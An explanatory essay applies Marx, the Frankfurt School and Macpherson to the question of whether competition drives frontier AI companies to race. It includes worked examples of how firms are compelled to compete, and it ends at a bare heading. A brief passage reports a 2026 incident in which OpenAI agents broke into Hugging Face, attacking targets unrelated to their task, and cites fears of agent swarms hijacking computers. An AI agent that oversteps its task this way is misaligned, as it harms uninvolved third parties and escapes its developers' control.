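# Capitalism, competition and misaligned incentives in AI development: the critical-theory argument and its evidence

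## What does the argument claim?

Critical theory is social theory that aims to help end domination by explaining how a society produces it. One of its oldest arguments is that firms that must outsell one another to survive end up pursuing gain without limit, even when the people who run them would rather not. Writers now use this argument to explain how the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, behave.

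It is puzzling that Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI keep building AI while their chief executives warn about its dangers. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI, managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and OpenAI's Sam Altman told the same meeting that people could lose control of the future to AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reported both warnings, along with both men's praise for the technology's benefits. In *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Outlook India discussed the warnings alongside Anthropic's preparations for a possible stock-market listing, and asked why companies that had spent years building ever more powerful systems were now warning about them.

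In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gave his reasons for continuing to develop AI: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Critical theorists do not need to claim that he is insincere. On one version of their account, his position largely determines what he does, so an insincere person in the same position would act in much the same way.

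### Who the critical theorists were

The argument comes from Karl Marx. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Theory (Frankfurt School)* (2023) places him among the Left Hegelians, who after Hegel's death in 1831 used his philosophy of freedom to criticize the religion and the state of their day. Marx added a critique of economics. By capital he meant money or assets that someone invests to get more money back, and in *Capital Volume One* he called turning the surplus into further capital "accumulation".

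In the narrow sense, "Critical Theory" means the Frankfurt School, a loose group around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt. Max Horkheimer, its director, proposed in 1931 that philosophers should work with psychologists, economists and students of culture. Theodor Adorno, Herbert Marcuse and Erich Fromm also belonged to the school's first generation. Marx had expected workers in advanced capitalist countries to transform society, but in Germany many of those workers were about to embrace fascism. The Frankfurt theorists turned to Freud to understand why people support an order that works against their interests. Fromm later used the term "social character" for the traits that most members of a group share because their way of life requires them.

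The Frankfurt School took from the sociologist Max Weber a worry about instrumental reason, which finds efficient means to ends without examining the ends themselves. Horkheimer and Adorno made this worry central to *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), but they traced the problem to humanity's earliest attempts to dominate nature, long before capitalism, which makes it hard to blame capitalism alone. Marcuse's *One-Dimensional Man* (1964) focused more on the profit-seeking economy of the United States, which he thought absorbed all opposition to itself.

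Jürgen Habermas, the best known of the later heirs, described markets and state bureaucracies as anonymous systems that push money and power into parts of life that depend on people reaching an understanding. Axel Honneth, Nancy Fraser and Rahel Jaeggi have continued the tradition, and Fraser in particular has returned to Marx.

C. B. Macpherson (1911–1987), a political theorist at the University of Toronto, was close to this tradition but not part of it. He drew heavily on Marx, but he wanted to revise liberal democracy and stop it from being equated with the market. He used the term "possessive individualism" for the view that a person owns himself and his capacities and owes society nothing for them.

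### The premises

These writers differ on a great deal. What an argument about AI companies needs from them comes down to this:

1. Firms in a market economy compete, and a firm's survival depends on profit.
2. This dependence compels firms to act in certain ways, selects certain people to run them, and forms the character of those who live by the market.
3. The conduct that results departs from what people need.
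4. Companies develop frontier AI under these conditions.
5. So the development of frontier AI will depart from what people need.

The premise about profit needs a small change to fit the AI industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credited Anthropic with only two consecutive profitable quarters and described the industry as a race to win market share and attract investors' cash. A company can operate for years on that cash, so "profit" has to include the profit that investors expect. This makes the pressure less automatic than it is for a baker with rent to pay, because a company can influence what its investors believe.

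The argument depends mostly on the premise that competing firms' conduct departs from what people need, which is too strong as stated. Bakers also compete for profit, and people get bread. A more careful version would say that when what is profitable differs from what is needed, competing firms tend to do what is profitable. Anyone making the argument would then have to show that the two differ in the case of AI.

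Externalities offer one reason to think so. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people not involved in the action that caused it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, noted that the agents' targets had nothing to do with their task and that the economic damage was minimal. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That figure is one executive's guess, but if anything like this happened, most of the cost would fall on people who had never bought anything from the company responsible. A company has less reason to prevent damage it does not expect to pay for, which is why the computer scientist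 Yoshua Bengio wants developers to carry compulsory liability insurance. He proposed this in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, at the same meeting that Amodei and Altman addressed.

Another reason is race dynamics, in which each developer goes faster or spends less on safety because its rivals might, even if none of them wants to race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a formal model of two competitors in which, under some conditions, both would prefer to pause but race anyway because each fears the other will not stop. The competitors in such a model could equally be governments or firms, so a race is not by itself evidence against capitalism.

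Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, which he calls "very real", but he thinks it can also reward care. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection, and he has a company to promote. It also doesn't show how large the effect is when the practice would cost a rival substantial money. Still, if competition can push in both directions, a defender of the argument has to prove that the downward pull is stronger than the upward one, not merely that it exists.

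Marcuse's critics, including Jaeggi, objected that he relied on an objective account of human needs, and that a theorist who claims to know what people need better than they do risks paternalism. The objection has little force when applied to the worst outcomes, because saying that people need to stay alive hardly requires a theory of human nature. It is much stronger against milder complaints. If millions of people enjoy talking to a flattering chatbot, a critic who says they need something else has to explain why.

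In the conclusion, "depart from what people need" could mean anything from a mediocre product to the end of civilisation, and the premises don't establish which. Predicting catastrophe requires separate claims about what AI systems can do. Someone can therefore accept or reject the whole argument whether they are terrified of AI or think the talk of catastrophe is hype.

### Compulsion, selection and formation

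The premise about what competition does to firms and people bundles together three claims that writers often run together.

The compulsion claim is that competition makes firms act in certain ways whatever their owners or managers want. Marx made this claim about overwork in factories, which he said did not depend on "the good or ill will of the individual capitalist" (quoted by the Goethe-Institut). The selection claim is that competition promotes people and firms that already have an acquisitive disposition and removes the others. An acquisitive disposition is a settled tendency to seek more wealth, power or status than one has. The formation claim is that living in a market society makes people acquisitive.

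Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, a manager at an AI company may think that a new model needs three more months of testing, and the company may still release it the next week.

Suppose an executive at an AI company must decide whether to approve a model's release. A rival is about to release its own, her customers will leave if she waits, and the company cannot survive without them. She approves the release but hates doing so. Her wants have not changed, the company has never favoured pushy people for her job, and anyone in her position would have made the same decision. Only the compulsion claim, that competition forces people's decisions, is true in this case.

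The selection claim is that the market can affect a company's decisions by determining who gets to make them, even when it neither forces those decisions nor creates the person's motives. Suppose an AI company has enough money and a long enough lead to delay a release by three months with little effect. Its managers compete for promotion, and those who ship fastest win. A manager who argued for waiting loses the post to a colleague who has craved status since childhood, for reasons unrelated to markets, and he approves the release.

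In another version of the case, the company is rich and promotes strictly by seniority. She has the job and nobody is pressing her. But twenty years among people who measure one another by income and rank have changed her, and she now wants the bonus more than she wants the tests, so she signs gladly. Here the formation claim alone explains her decision.

Real companies presumably contain a mixture of these, but the distinction matters because they call for different remedies. A rule requiring every company to test for three more months would help the manager who signs unwillingly, but the ambitious colleague would look for a way around it. And if the formation claim is right, the society that shaped him also shaped the people who write and enforce the rule.

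The three claims also need different evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as support for another, or to count evidence that supports none of them. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) admits that for years he played down the dangers of AI because he needed to believe that his work was harmless. This looks like formation because his occupation shaped his beliefs, but he wanted to continue research he loved, which is not acquisitiveness. The letter's advice bears on selection, since if researchers who put safety first leave the companies, the people who remain will on average care about it less. The fit is again loose, because the selection claim is that competition removes such people, and a researcher who resigns on principle leaves by choice.

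The industry's own leaders argue about whether competition forces AI companies to race. Bengio told the Security Council that nobody should accept the companies' claim that they are locked in a race. He said the race is "not a law of nature" and that the companies chose it and can slow down. Altman partly agreed. According to Zee News' *'Too powerful, too intimidating'*, he said that AI companies were not necessarily locked into a race, and that they had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reported that Amodei promised Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make its releases safe.

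Promising to slow down requires little sacrifice at the time. But if all three men are right, the compulsion claim, taken strictly, is currently false of these companies. A critic who blames the market for their speed must then turn to selection or formation, or make the weaker claim that competition makes slowing down expensive but not impossible. Amodei seems to hold this weaker claim. He recommends *coordinated* pacing because it would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage, which implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some. The strength of the compulsion claim depends on how large that loss would be, which is an empirical question.

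### Incentives of companies and goals of AI systems

The word "misaligned" has two uses in these debates, and confusing them causes a lot of harm. AI alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. Altman gave the Council a broader description, which Zee News summarised as keeping AI systems under human control and having them reflect human values. On either description, a misaligned system is a technical failure, because its developers trained something other than what they wanted. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face are an example, since nobody had asked them to.

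In this argument, misaligned incentives are rewards that lead a company or person away from what they, or those they affect, would choose on reflection. Incentives can be misaligned in this sense even when nothing is wrong with the AI system itself.

Either problem can occur without the other. A charity with unlimited funds, no rivals and the best intentions could train a dangerous system, because nobody yet knows how to train a reliably safe one. And a company under heavy commercial pressure could cause harm with a system that does exactly what its developers intend, if they intend it to keep lonely people subscribed.

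The critical-theory argument is about incentives. It connects to the goals of AI systems only through a further causal claim, that a company in a hurry tests less and so is more likely to release a system that does things nobody wanted. Amodei makes this claim when he warns that companies chasing revenue can lower one another's standards and so make the dangers of AI "more acute", and he lists loss of control among those dangers. "More acute" is the right strength for the claim because the effect of haste depends on how hard the technical problem is. Rushed companies may still solve the problem if it turns out to be easy, and even patient ones will fail if it is hard enough, so the argument matters most when the difficulty is somewhere in between.

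## How does competition compel firms?

Companies often accept losses to get things they want, so competition forces a company to keep pace only if continued losses from slowing down would put it out of business. Marx tried to show why firms under capitalism are normally in this position, and he gave a worked example in shillings and pence.

### Money that must return as more money

Marx begins with two ways of using a market. A peasant sells corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, because a commodity becomes money, which becomes another commodity. The peasant wanted clothes and can stop once he has them. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He begins and ends with money, so the exchange would be pointless unless he ended with more of it. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment, which he calls surplus value.

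A manufacturer does the same thing but adds a production stage (P), so *Capital Volume II* gives his circuit as M–C…P…C′–M′. He buys materials, hires workers to turn them into a product worth more than what went into it, and sells that product.

The peasant's need for clothes limits his trading, but nothing comparable limits the merchant's. The merchant's £110 differs from his original £100 only in amount, so whatever reason he had for turning £100 into £110 is an equally good reason for turning £110 into more. If he locks the money in a chest, it will never grow, and if he spends it on dinner, it is no longer capital. Marx cites Aristotle, who distinguished running a household, which has a limit, from making money, which has none. In the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks from 1857 and 1858, Marx also quotes the clergyman Thomas Chalmers, who says a merchant's great object is to turn a fortune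 of £20,000 this year into £24,000 next year, even if money has lost so much value that £24,000 buys no more than £20,000 did.

Marx says that if someone aims at expanding value, that aim has no built-in stopping point. It doesn't follow that anyone has to adopt the aim, since the merchant could buy a cottage with his £110 and retire.

Marx's definition of a capitalist excludes this merchant. A person functions as a capitalist, he says, only in so far as getting more and more wealth is his sole motive, and to that extent he is "capital personified". The merchant in his cottage has stopped being a capitalist, so he isn't a counterexample. But the definition doesn't establish how actual owners behave. *The General Formula for Capital*, a commentary on this chapter, observes that Marx rarely mentions owners who would rather consume than invest, because he is interested in capitalists as functionaries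 of capital. To apply the definition to real owners, Marx has to show that an owner who stops expanding his firm will lose it.

Marx says that a miser's passion for wealth is a personal quirk, while a capitalist's is the effect of a "social mechanism" in which he is only one wheel. As industry develops, running a given business takes more and more capital, and competition forces the owner to keep increasing his capital just to preserve it. If this is right, an owner who only wants to keep what he has must act roughly as a greedy one would.

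### A worked example

In his chapter on relative surplus value, Marx imagines a firm that makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day and sells them for one shilling (twelve pence) each. Each article uses up sixpence worth of "means of production", such as materials and tools. The firm therefore spends six shillings a day on means of production and another five on wages, which leaves one of the twelve shillings it takes in.

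Now one owner finds a way to make 24 articles in the same day with the same workers. His means of production cost twice as much, twelve shillings, and his wage bill stays at five. To sell twice as many articles, he lowers his price to tenpence each. He takes in twenty shillings, spends seventeen and keeps three.

His rivals have changed nothing, but if they have to match his price, each of them takes in ten shillings a day and spends eleven. Each then loses a shilling a day where it used to gain one. Marx doesn't do this calculation himself, but it follows from his figures, and the claim that competition compels firms depends on it.

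| Situation | Articles a day | Price each | Revenue | Means of production | Wages | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm uses the old method | 12 | 12 pence | 12 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |
| The innovator, after cutting his price | 24 | 10 pence | 20 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 3 shillings |
| A rival with the old method at the innovator's price | 12 | 10 pence | 10 shillings | 6 shillings | 5 shillings | −1 shilling |
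| Every firm uses the new method | 24 | 9 pence | 18 shillings | 12 shillings | 5 shillings | 1 shilling |

The extra gain disappears once the whole trade has adopted the new method. On Marx's figures the price then settles at ninepence, and every firm is back to a surplus of one shilling, although it makes twice as much. A firm that still used the old method would lose two shillings a day. (Surpluses can rise again if the cheaper article is something workers live on, because wages can then fall. Marx's chapter is mainly about this.)

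Marx explains the prices in his example by the labour time that goes into the goods. Most economists now reject that theory, but the example doesn't depend on it. The innovator spends eight and a half pence on each article and his rivals spend eleven, so at any price between the two he makes a profit and they make a loss.

Accumulation matters because a firm that adopts the new method must lay out seventeen shillings a day instead of eleven. An owner who has saved his surplus for six days has the extra six shillings. An owner who spent each shilling on wine has to find a lender, and if he can't, he has to keep the old method and bear its losses. So even an owner who never wanted his firm to grow has reason to save.

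Marx says that the innovator has a "motive" to cheapen his goods, and that competition "forces" his rivals to follow. The innovator was making a shilling a day and could have carried on making it, so nothing compelled him to use the new method unless he feared that someone else would find it first. Compulsion can explain why the rest of a trade follows the innovator, but his own decision needs another explanation.

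The customers are also no worse off, since they now pay ninepence for something that used to cost a shilling. Competition compels firms to cut costs, and whether this is harmful depends on how they cut them.

### Reluctant and willing manufacturers

Marx was most concerned about overwork, especially of children. In a footnote, he describes an 1863 petition by 26 firms that owned potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood's. He says competition did not allow them to limit children's hours voluntarily. The firms said they deplored the evils in their trade, but that "it would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement", and asked for a law instead. The petition is good evidence that competition can stop firms from behaving as they would prefer, though it is weakened by its reliance on the firms' own account of their motives.

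The same footnote describes a case from the cotton mills of Blackburn. When cotton became expensive, the manufacturers agreed to shorten working hours until November 1871. The wealthier ones, who combined spinning with weaving, used the drop in output to expand at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then urged their workers to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised them money for it.

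But many manufacturers acted willingly. Marx's chapter also describes how they fought the Factory Act of 1833, which limited the working hours of children and young people. Their pressure led the government to propose in 1835 that childhood end at 12 instead of 13, but the House of Commons refused. The Act let owners start, interrupt and resume a child's work at any moment, and they did this so much that inspectors said they could not enforce the limits. Some manufacturers who had obeyed the law complained to Parliament about the "immoral competition" of those who broke it.

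The compulsion claim is consistent with both groups, because it requires only that unwilling owners had to behave much as willing ones did, whether or not most owners were unwilling. The obedient manufacturers were complaining about this pressure.

### Does the pressure come from rivals or from capital?

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx describes competition as the inner nature of capital appearing as an external necessity. Every firm tends to expand, and each experiences the others' expansion as outside pressure, which Marx likens to a constant order to "march, march!"

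Whether rivalry produces the drive to expand or only enforces it affects what a monopolist would do. If rivalry produces the drive, a firm that got rid of its rivals could stop expanding, but if the drive belongs to capital, the firm would keep expanding without them. Marx seems to favour the second view. He says that nobody can analyse competition scientifically without first understanding capital, just as nobody can understand the apparent motions of the planets without knowing their real ones. However, a monopolist who expands when no rival threatens him is not an example of competition compelling a firm, because he is doing what he or his shareholders want.

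In the *Grundrisse*, Marx also complains that economists understood competition only negatively, as the absence of monopolies, guilds and legal restrictions. Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, develops this complaint, arguing that economists treat competition as a natural way for people to interact and mention power only when competition is missing, as under a monopoly. On his reading of Marx, competition is itself a form of coercion. It developed together with capital, and as it spread it made a competitive "human nature" look natural. If Palermo is right, people will tend to attribute the conduct of an executive who loves to win to his temperament, when his position at a competing firm would have required the same conduct anyway.

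Palermo's claim is historical, and he supports it mainly by interpreting Marx. But he also says that Roman law treated competition as something to protect from market power long before capitalism, so at least part of the outlook he criticises is older than the system he blames for it. He could reply that the Romans found competition useful without thinking it was human nature. His point here concerns what people *believe* about human nature, not whether markets make them more competitive.

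### Power without orders

In *Mute Compulsion*, Mau (2019) asks how capitalism survives despite its crises and the resistance to it. He says that previous answers mostly relied on violence, which acts on people's bodies, and ideology, which acts on how they see the world. Mau adds economic power, which acts on people indirectly by changing the material conditions they depend on to live. For example, an employer doesn't have to threaten or persuade someone who can only buy food by working for a wage. The book's title comes from Marx, who wrote that the "mute compulsion of economic relations" is normally enough to keep workers under the control of capitalists.

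The economist Milton Friedman argued that market exchange must benefit both sides, because a household can always produce for itself instead. Mau replies that this assumes people can live outside the market, and that the market looks like a sphere of freedom only because of this assumption. The disagreement is partly about facts, since Friedman's argument works for a family with a farm but not for one in a rented flat.

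Mau's main example is the worker's dependence on capital, but he also has a chapter on "horizontal" power, and the idea fits competing firms well. In Marx's example, the innovator lowers his price, and his rivals can no longer stay in business by working as they did before, though he gives them no orders and may not even know who they are.

The comparison between firms and workers has limits, though. A worker who can't sell her labour may go hungry, but an owner who closes a failing firm may still have a house and savings, and a shareholder can sell her shares and buy others. Competition threatens the firm rather than its owners, so "the firm had to do it" means "the firm had to do it to stay in business". Staying in business and keeping a livelihood are much the same for a small potter, who is market dependent, meaning that he must sell successfully to keep his livelihood, but they are very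 different for a rich investor.

### How much slack do firms have?

The obvious objection to the compulsion claim is that many firms have slack. Marx's example includes a little, since the old method costs elevenpence an article and the original price is a shilling, so the price can fall by a penny before anyone makes a loss. A firm with market power has more. If it holds a patent or owns the only shop in town, its customers may keep paying a shilling whatever a distant rival charges. Savings also provide slack, and a firm with thirty shillings in the bank can lose a shilling a day for a month. If a firm's owners are willing to go without profit for years, its manager can do many things that a strict profit-seeker would not. The compulsion claim is false of such firms while their slack lasts, because they have a choice about how to act.

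Marx knew that successful owners had money to spare. He quotes a Dr Aikin, who wrote in 1795 about the manufacturers of Manchester. The early ones made low profits and lived like misers, but by the end of the eighteenth century their successors had taken to luxury. Marx describes the later capitalist as torn between accumulating wealth and enjoying it. He adds that some extravagance becomes a business necessity, because displaying wealth helps an owner get credit. But if thrift and extravagance both count as obeying competition, it's hard to see what would count as a free choice by an owner.

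The better Marxist reply is that slack doesn't last. While a firm has slack, its rivals reinvest their profits, and in a few years they have lower costs. High profits also attract firms from other industries, which push the price down. The idea that capital moves between industries is not specifically Marxist, and the *Grundrisse* attributes a version of it to the economist David Ricardo. A firm that needs new money must also offer investors a return at least as high as they could get elsewhere.

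The growth of giant firms doesn't necessarily end the pressure either. Palermo cites Lenin, who wrote in 1917 that competition was turning into monopoly. As Palermo reads him, Lenin thought competition still coerced firms, but at a higher stage. This is plausible where a few giants are fighting over the same customers, but less so where they have divided the customers among themselves.

The strength of the reply depends on how fast new investment and new firms arrive. A new bakery can open in months, but if entering an industry takes ten years and billions of pounds, the existing firms have ten years in which they can choose to do a great deal of good or harm. A Marxist who says only that competition wins "eventually" has made the claim impossible to test, since any firm that seems free of pressure today might come under it later. It would be better to treat compulsion as a matter of degree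 and ask how far, and for how long, a particular firm can depart from the most profitable course before it can no longer pay its bills or raise money. A small pottery might last a few weeks, while a company with a very rich and patient owner might last decades.

Slack gives a firm the option of restraint, but the firm may not take it. In Blackburn, the richer mills had the most room to honour the spirit of the agreement, yet they exploited it. The small employers were under pressure because the large ones had chosen to expand. Showing that a firm has slack therefore refutes the claim that competition compelled it, but doesn't make its conduct any better. If anything, its owners are more to blame, because they could have acted differently.

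### How to tell whether a firm is compelled

Asking a firm's leaders won't settle whether competition compels it. An executive who has done something unpopular has an obvious reason to say competition left him no choice. But Marx thought capitalists experience the coercive laws of competition as their own motives, in which case an owner could be compelled and still sincerely believe he was doing as he pleased.

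Changes in a firm's circumstances can help show whether it is compelled by competition or choosing. If competition compels the firm, it should act much the same under a chief executive with a different temperament, but quite differently if its main rival disappears. If the firm is choosing, the new chief executive should matter more.

Firms that refuse to follow the rest of their trade also help test whether competition compels the others. If they survive and merely earn less, the others could probably have refused too. If most of them close, the compulsion claim looks much stronger. Firms that closed are easy to overlook, however, and counting only the survivors makes refusal look less risky than it was.

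A firm's attitude to regulation is also evidence of whether competition compels it. A firm that cuts corners only because its rivals do should welcome a rule that binds them all, while one that likes cutting corners should oppose the rule or evade it. By this test, the Staffordshire potters look compelled, and the owners who made the Factory Act unenforceable do not. But a large firm might support a rule because it will hurt smaller rivals more, or support it publicly while lobbying against it privately. Its support is stronger evidence if it backs a specific rule that will cost it money, and then obeys it.

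The most direct evidence that competition compels a firm would be an estimate of how much it would lose by holding back, compared with how much it can afford to lose. In Marx's example, the loss is a shilling a day. For a company deciding whether to delay an AI model by three months, the loss would include lost customers and investment. The people best placed to estimate these amounts usually work for the company.

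## Why would a contented person have to seek more?

Marx's argument about competition concerns firms, whose owners have already put money into a market. In *The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* (1962), C. B. Macpherson made a similar argument about everyone, including people who own nothing but their ability to work and are content to go on living as they do. He argued that in one kind of society even these people must compete for more, because some of their neighbours want more.

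### Owning oneself

Macpherson found possessive individualism in seventeenth-century English political writers, especially the philosophers Thomas Hobbes and John Locke. Cunningham (2019) quotes his summary of it in *The Political Thought of C.B. Macpherson*. On this view, people are free when their only relations with others are ones they enter for their own benefit. Each person owns himself and his capacities, and owes society nothing for them. He may sell his labour, but not his whole person. Society consists of relations between owners, and the state exists to protect those owners and keep their dealings orderly.

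Lindsay (2012) points out in *Possessive Individualism at 50* that "possessive" refers to how people regard their own labour, rather than to greed. They think of it as something they have, and can therefore sell, rather than as part of who they are. Someone who wants very little can be possessive in this sense if she thinks of her working week as hers to rent out.

Macpherson thought this was a fairly realistic picture of people in a market society. But he objected that liberal thinkers took it for a picture of human nature and used it to justify the inequalities that markets produce.

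### Three kinds of society

Macpherson compared three models. In a status society, custom or authority fixes each person's work and reward, and nobody owns land outright. In a simple market society, people own their land and tools and trade what they make, but nobody sells his labour. Macpherson called the third model the possessive market society. LSU's *Notes on CB Macpherson, The Political Theory of Possessive Individualism* give its eight postulates, which are roughly these:

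1. No authority assigns people their work.
2. No authority sets their reward for it.
3. The state enforces contracts.
4. Everyone rationally tries to get as much as possible of what they want.
5. Each person owns his capacity to work and may sell it.
6. Individuals own land and may sell it.
7. Some people want more than they have.
8. Some people have more energy, skill or possessions than others.

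It makes more sense to read the fourth postulate as saying that people choose efficient means to whatever they want, even if that is only a modest wage and free evenings. If it meant that everyone wanted unlimited wealth, the seventh postulate would be redundant.

Macpherson said that if he had to pick a single criterion for such a society, it would be that labour is a commodity (quoted in Leiss, 1988, *C. B. Macpherson*). The markets in land and labour, together with the differences in the eighth postulate, soon produce two classes, those who own the land and those who have to work for them.

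### From a few ambitious people to everyone

Suppose that most people in a village are satisfied and a few want more.

In a status society, ambitious people have few lawful ways to harm the others. A peasant holds his strip of land by custom, so his neighbour can't compete for it by offering the lord a higher rent. The neighbour could try to seize it, but that would break the rules.

In a simple market society, an ambitious weaver can work through the night and sell more cloth, but only as much as he can weave himself. He can't hire the other weavers, and they own their looms, so they can mostly carry on as before.

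In a possessive market society, someone who wants more can hire twenty people, buy the field next door and outbid a contented tenant for her lease. If she has no land, someone else can offer her employer longer hours for the same wage. Everything she depends on is for sale, so she can keep it only by matching what others offer. To match them, she needs more money, skill or effort than before, even though she wants nothing new. Macpherson concluded that only where labour is a commodity "could all individuals be in this continual competitive power relationship" (quoted in Lindsay).

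Competition can push contented people to work more even without a labour market. A weaver who works all night lowers the price of cloth slightly, and if enough weavers do it, the contented ones will have to work longer too. A labour market makes this pressure much greater, because an ambitious person can then hire other people as well as working longer himself.

### Ten employees

Suppose a firm has ten employees who each work 40 hours a week. Eight of them like their jobs, think their pay is fair and want to be home for dinner. The other two want promotion. The firm dismisses anyone whose hours stay below the team's average.

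While everyone works 40 hours, the average is 40 and everyone is safe. Then the two ambitious employees go up to 50. The average rises to 42, which leaves the other eight below it, so they go up to 42. But their extra hours raise the average to 43.6. When they match that, the average rises to about 44.9. This continues until all ten people are working almost 50 hours.

The eight still want what they wanted at the start, but now have less of it. The two haven't gained much either, because they no longer stand out, and they may decide to try 55. A single ambitious employee would have had the same effect, but more slowly.

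Eight of the ten people working 50 hours behave acquisitively without having an acquisitive disposition, though an observer would probably conclude that all ten were ambitious. This supports the compulsion claim, but not the formation claim that living in a market society makes people acquisitive, because nobody's desires change in the example. The example also doesn't explain where the other two got their ambition, which they may have been born with.

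Macpherson believed that markets shape people's desires, but Leiss complains that he gave no argument that the marketplace creates wants and tastes. The inference about contented people can't supply that argument, because it doesn't depend on the marketplace creating them.

The result also depends on how far below the average the firm lets employees fall. If it allows a gap of up to two hours, the eight can stay at 40 indefinitely, because the ambitious pair raise the average only to 42. If it allows only one hour, the eight end up at 45.

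### Did Hobbes and Locke think this?

Much of the criticism of Macpherson concerns his reading of past philosophers. Hobbes argued that without a sovereign to keep order, people would live in a state of nature, which would be a war of all against all. Macpherson thought Hobbes had reached this view by imagining the English of his own day without law but with the desires they had acquired in a market society. Some of Hobbes's writing supports this reading. He wrote that a man's worth is his price, and that when people meet to trade, each one "regards not his Fellow, but his Businesse", a passage that First Things' *State of nature?* reproduces from Macpherson's discussion.

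The philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1964), in *Hobbes, Locke and Professor Macpherson*, called Macpherson's book "an intellectual achievement of the first order" but rejected its main thesis. He agreed that Hobbes drew on the people around him, though Hobbes thought he was describing people everywhere and said that American Indians lived in a state of nature. Two people who want the same cave to sleep in are enough for a conflict, even if neither has ever seen a market. Hobbes also lived through decades of religious war and assassination, which Berlin thought could explain his fear of disorder at least as well as the rise of the bourgeoisie. Berlin also asked whether Thrasymachus and Callicles, the ruthless characters in Plato's dialogues, lived in a market society too, as they must have if the market produced the struggle for power.

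Macpherson could reply that writers often take for granted things they never state. This is true, but it makes his thesis hard to test, and he knew that an unstated assumption needs evidence. In *C.B. Macpherson's "Hobbes"*, Carmichael (1983) searched *Leviathan* for the assumption that everyone's power opposes everyone else's, and found no direct evidence of it. Hobbes did write in the earlier *Elements of Law* that power is "the excess of the power of one above that of another". Read (1991) quotes this line in discussing the common view that Hobbes thought one person's gain in power must be another's loss. The line fits the ten employees, whose extra hours help them only if their colleagues work fewer. But Carmichael observes that it is about one man and another, which doesn't imply that everyone opposes everyone.

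Others dispute Hobbes's connection with free markets. Taylor, writing in *The Independent Review*, says that Hobbes's subordination of economics to politics has more in common with mercantilism. This doesn't refute Macpherson, whose Hobbes wanted a strong state precisely to enforce the rules of the market, but it makes Hobbes a less obvious spokesman for capitalism.

Berlin found Macpherson's reading of Locke more convincing. Locke first said that people may take from nature only what they can use before it spoils, and only if they leave enough for others. He then argued that money removes the first limit because it doesn't spoil, and that farming removes the second because it makes the land so productive that even a landless labourer lives better than he would have without it. Locke also assumed that a man owns the turf his servant cuts, which treats the servant's labour as something the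 master has bought. Berlin accepted all this, but he rejected Macpherson's further claim that Locke gave full rationality and full rights only to people with property, since Locke said that everyone except lunatics and idiots could know the natural law.

James Tully, a historian of political thought, later challenged the part Berlin had accepted. He argued that Locke never defended unlimited private property, and that the servant in Locke's theory sells a particular service, not his labour power in general.

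Carmichael concluded that possessive individualism cannot properly be attributed to Hobbes at all, so Lindsay can't be right when he writes that none of these critics, to his knowledge, has denied that the postulates are present in the early liberals' theories. The texts partly support Macpherson's reading of Locke, but his reading of Hobbes is mostly a reconstruction.

None of this affects the example of the eight employees. Even if Hobbes never thought about markets, the average would still rise to 42 hours when two people started working 50.

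### Objections to the model

Other criticisms do bear on the inference. Carmichael argues that a universal struggle for power can arise without Macpherson's kind of society, and Hobbes gives an example. He says in *Leviathan* that people seek ever more power, and that even those who could be content with a moderate amount may need more to secure what they already have. This predicament doesn't require a market in labour. A farmer with a well-armed neighbour is in the same position, whether or not the neighbour means any harm.

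So Macpherson showed at most that a possessive market is sufficient to draw contented people into competition, not that it is necessary. That is enough to explain why employees work long hours, but not to conclude that they would have their evenings free without the market.

Carmichael also suspects that the argument is circular. People who all buy or sell power in one market will naturally compete over its price, but Macpherson was supposed to establish that everyone is in such a market. The example of the ten employees avoids this circularity by stating the firm's rule at the outset, so it shows only what happens under such a rule. Macpherson offered little evidence on how many people actually work under one.

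Many contented people don't have to. Some have tenure, savings or a second offer, and someone who can easily find another job at 40 hours doesn't need to match her colleagues' hours. The pressure falls only on people who are market dependent. Leiss thinks Macpherson fixed his picture of capitalism early in life and missed the importance of later changes to it. He describes the rich democracies as "quasi-market" societies, in which governments regulate business and give people a minimum income. Like the firm's two hours of tolerance, these measures allow some people to fall behind without losing everything.

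The eight employees might also refuse together. A firm can replace one person who goes home at five, but it can hardly dismiss eight of its ten staff at once. The compulsion in Macpherson's model falls on people one at a time, and it weakens when they can make and keep agreements.

Leiss also objects that Macpherson never said whether a full market society has to be capitalist. Suppose the ten employees bought the firm and ran it as a cooperative. Nobody would be selling labour to a capitalist, and they could vote to go home at five. But if a rival cooperative worked until seven and charged less, they might have to work longer too. Macpherson usually wrote "capitalist market society" as if the two words belonged together, and his argument doesn't show whether the pressure comes from capitalism or from the market.

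### Consumers and developers

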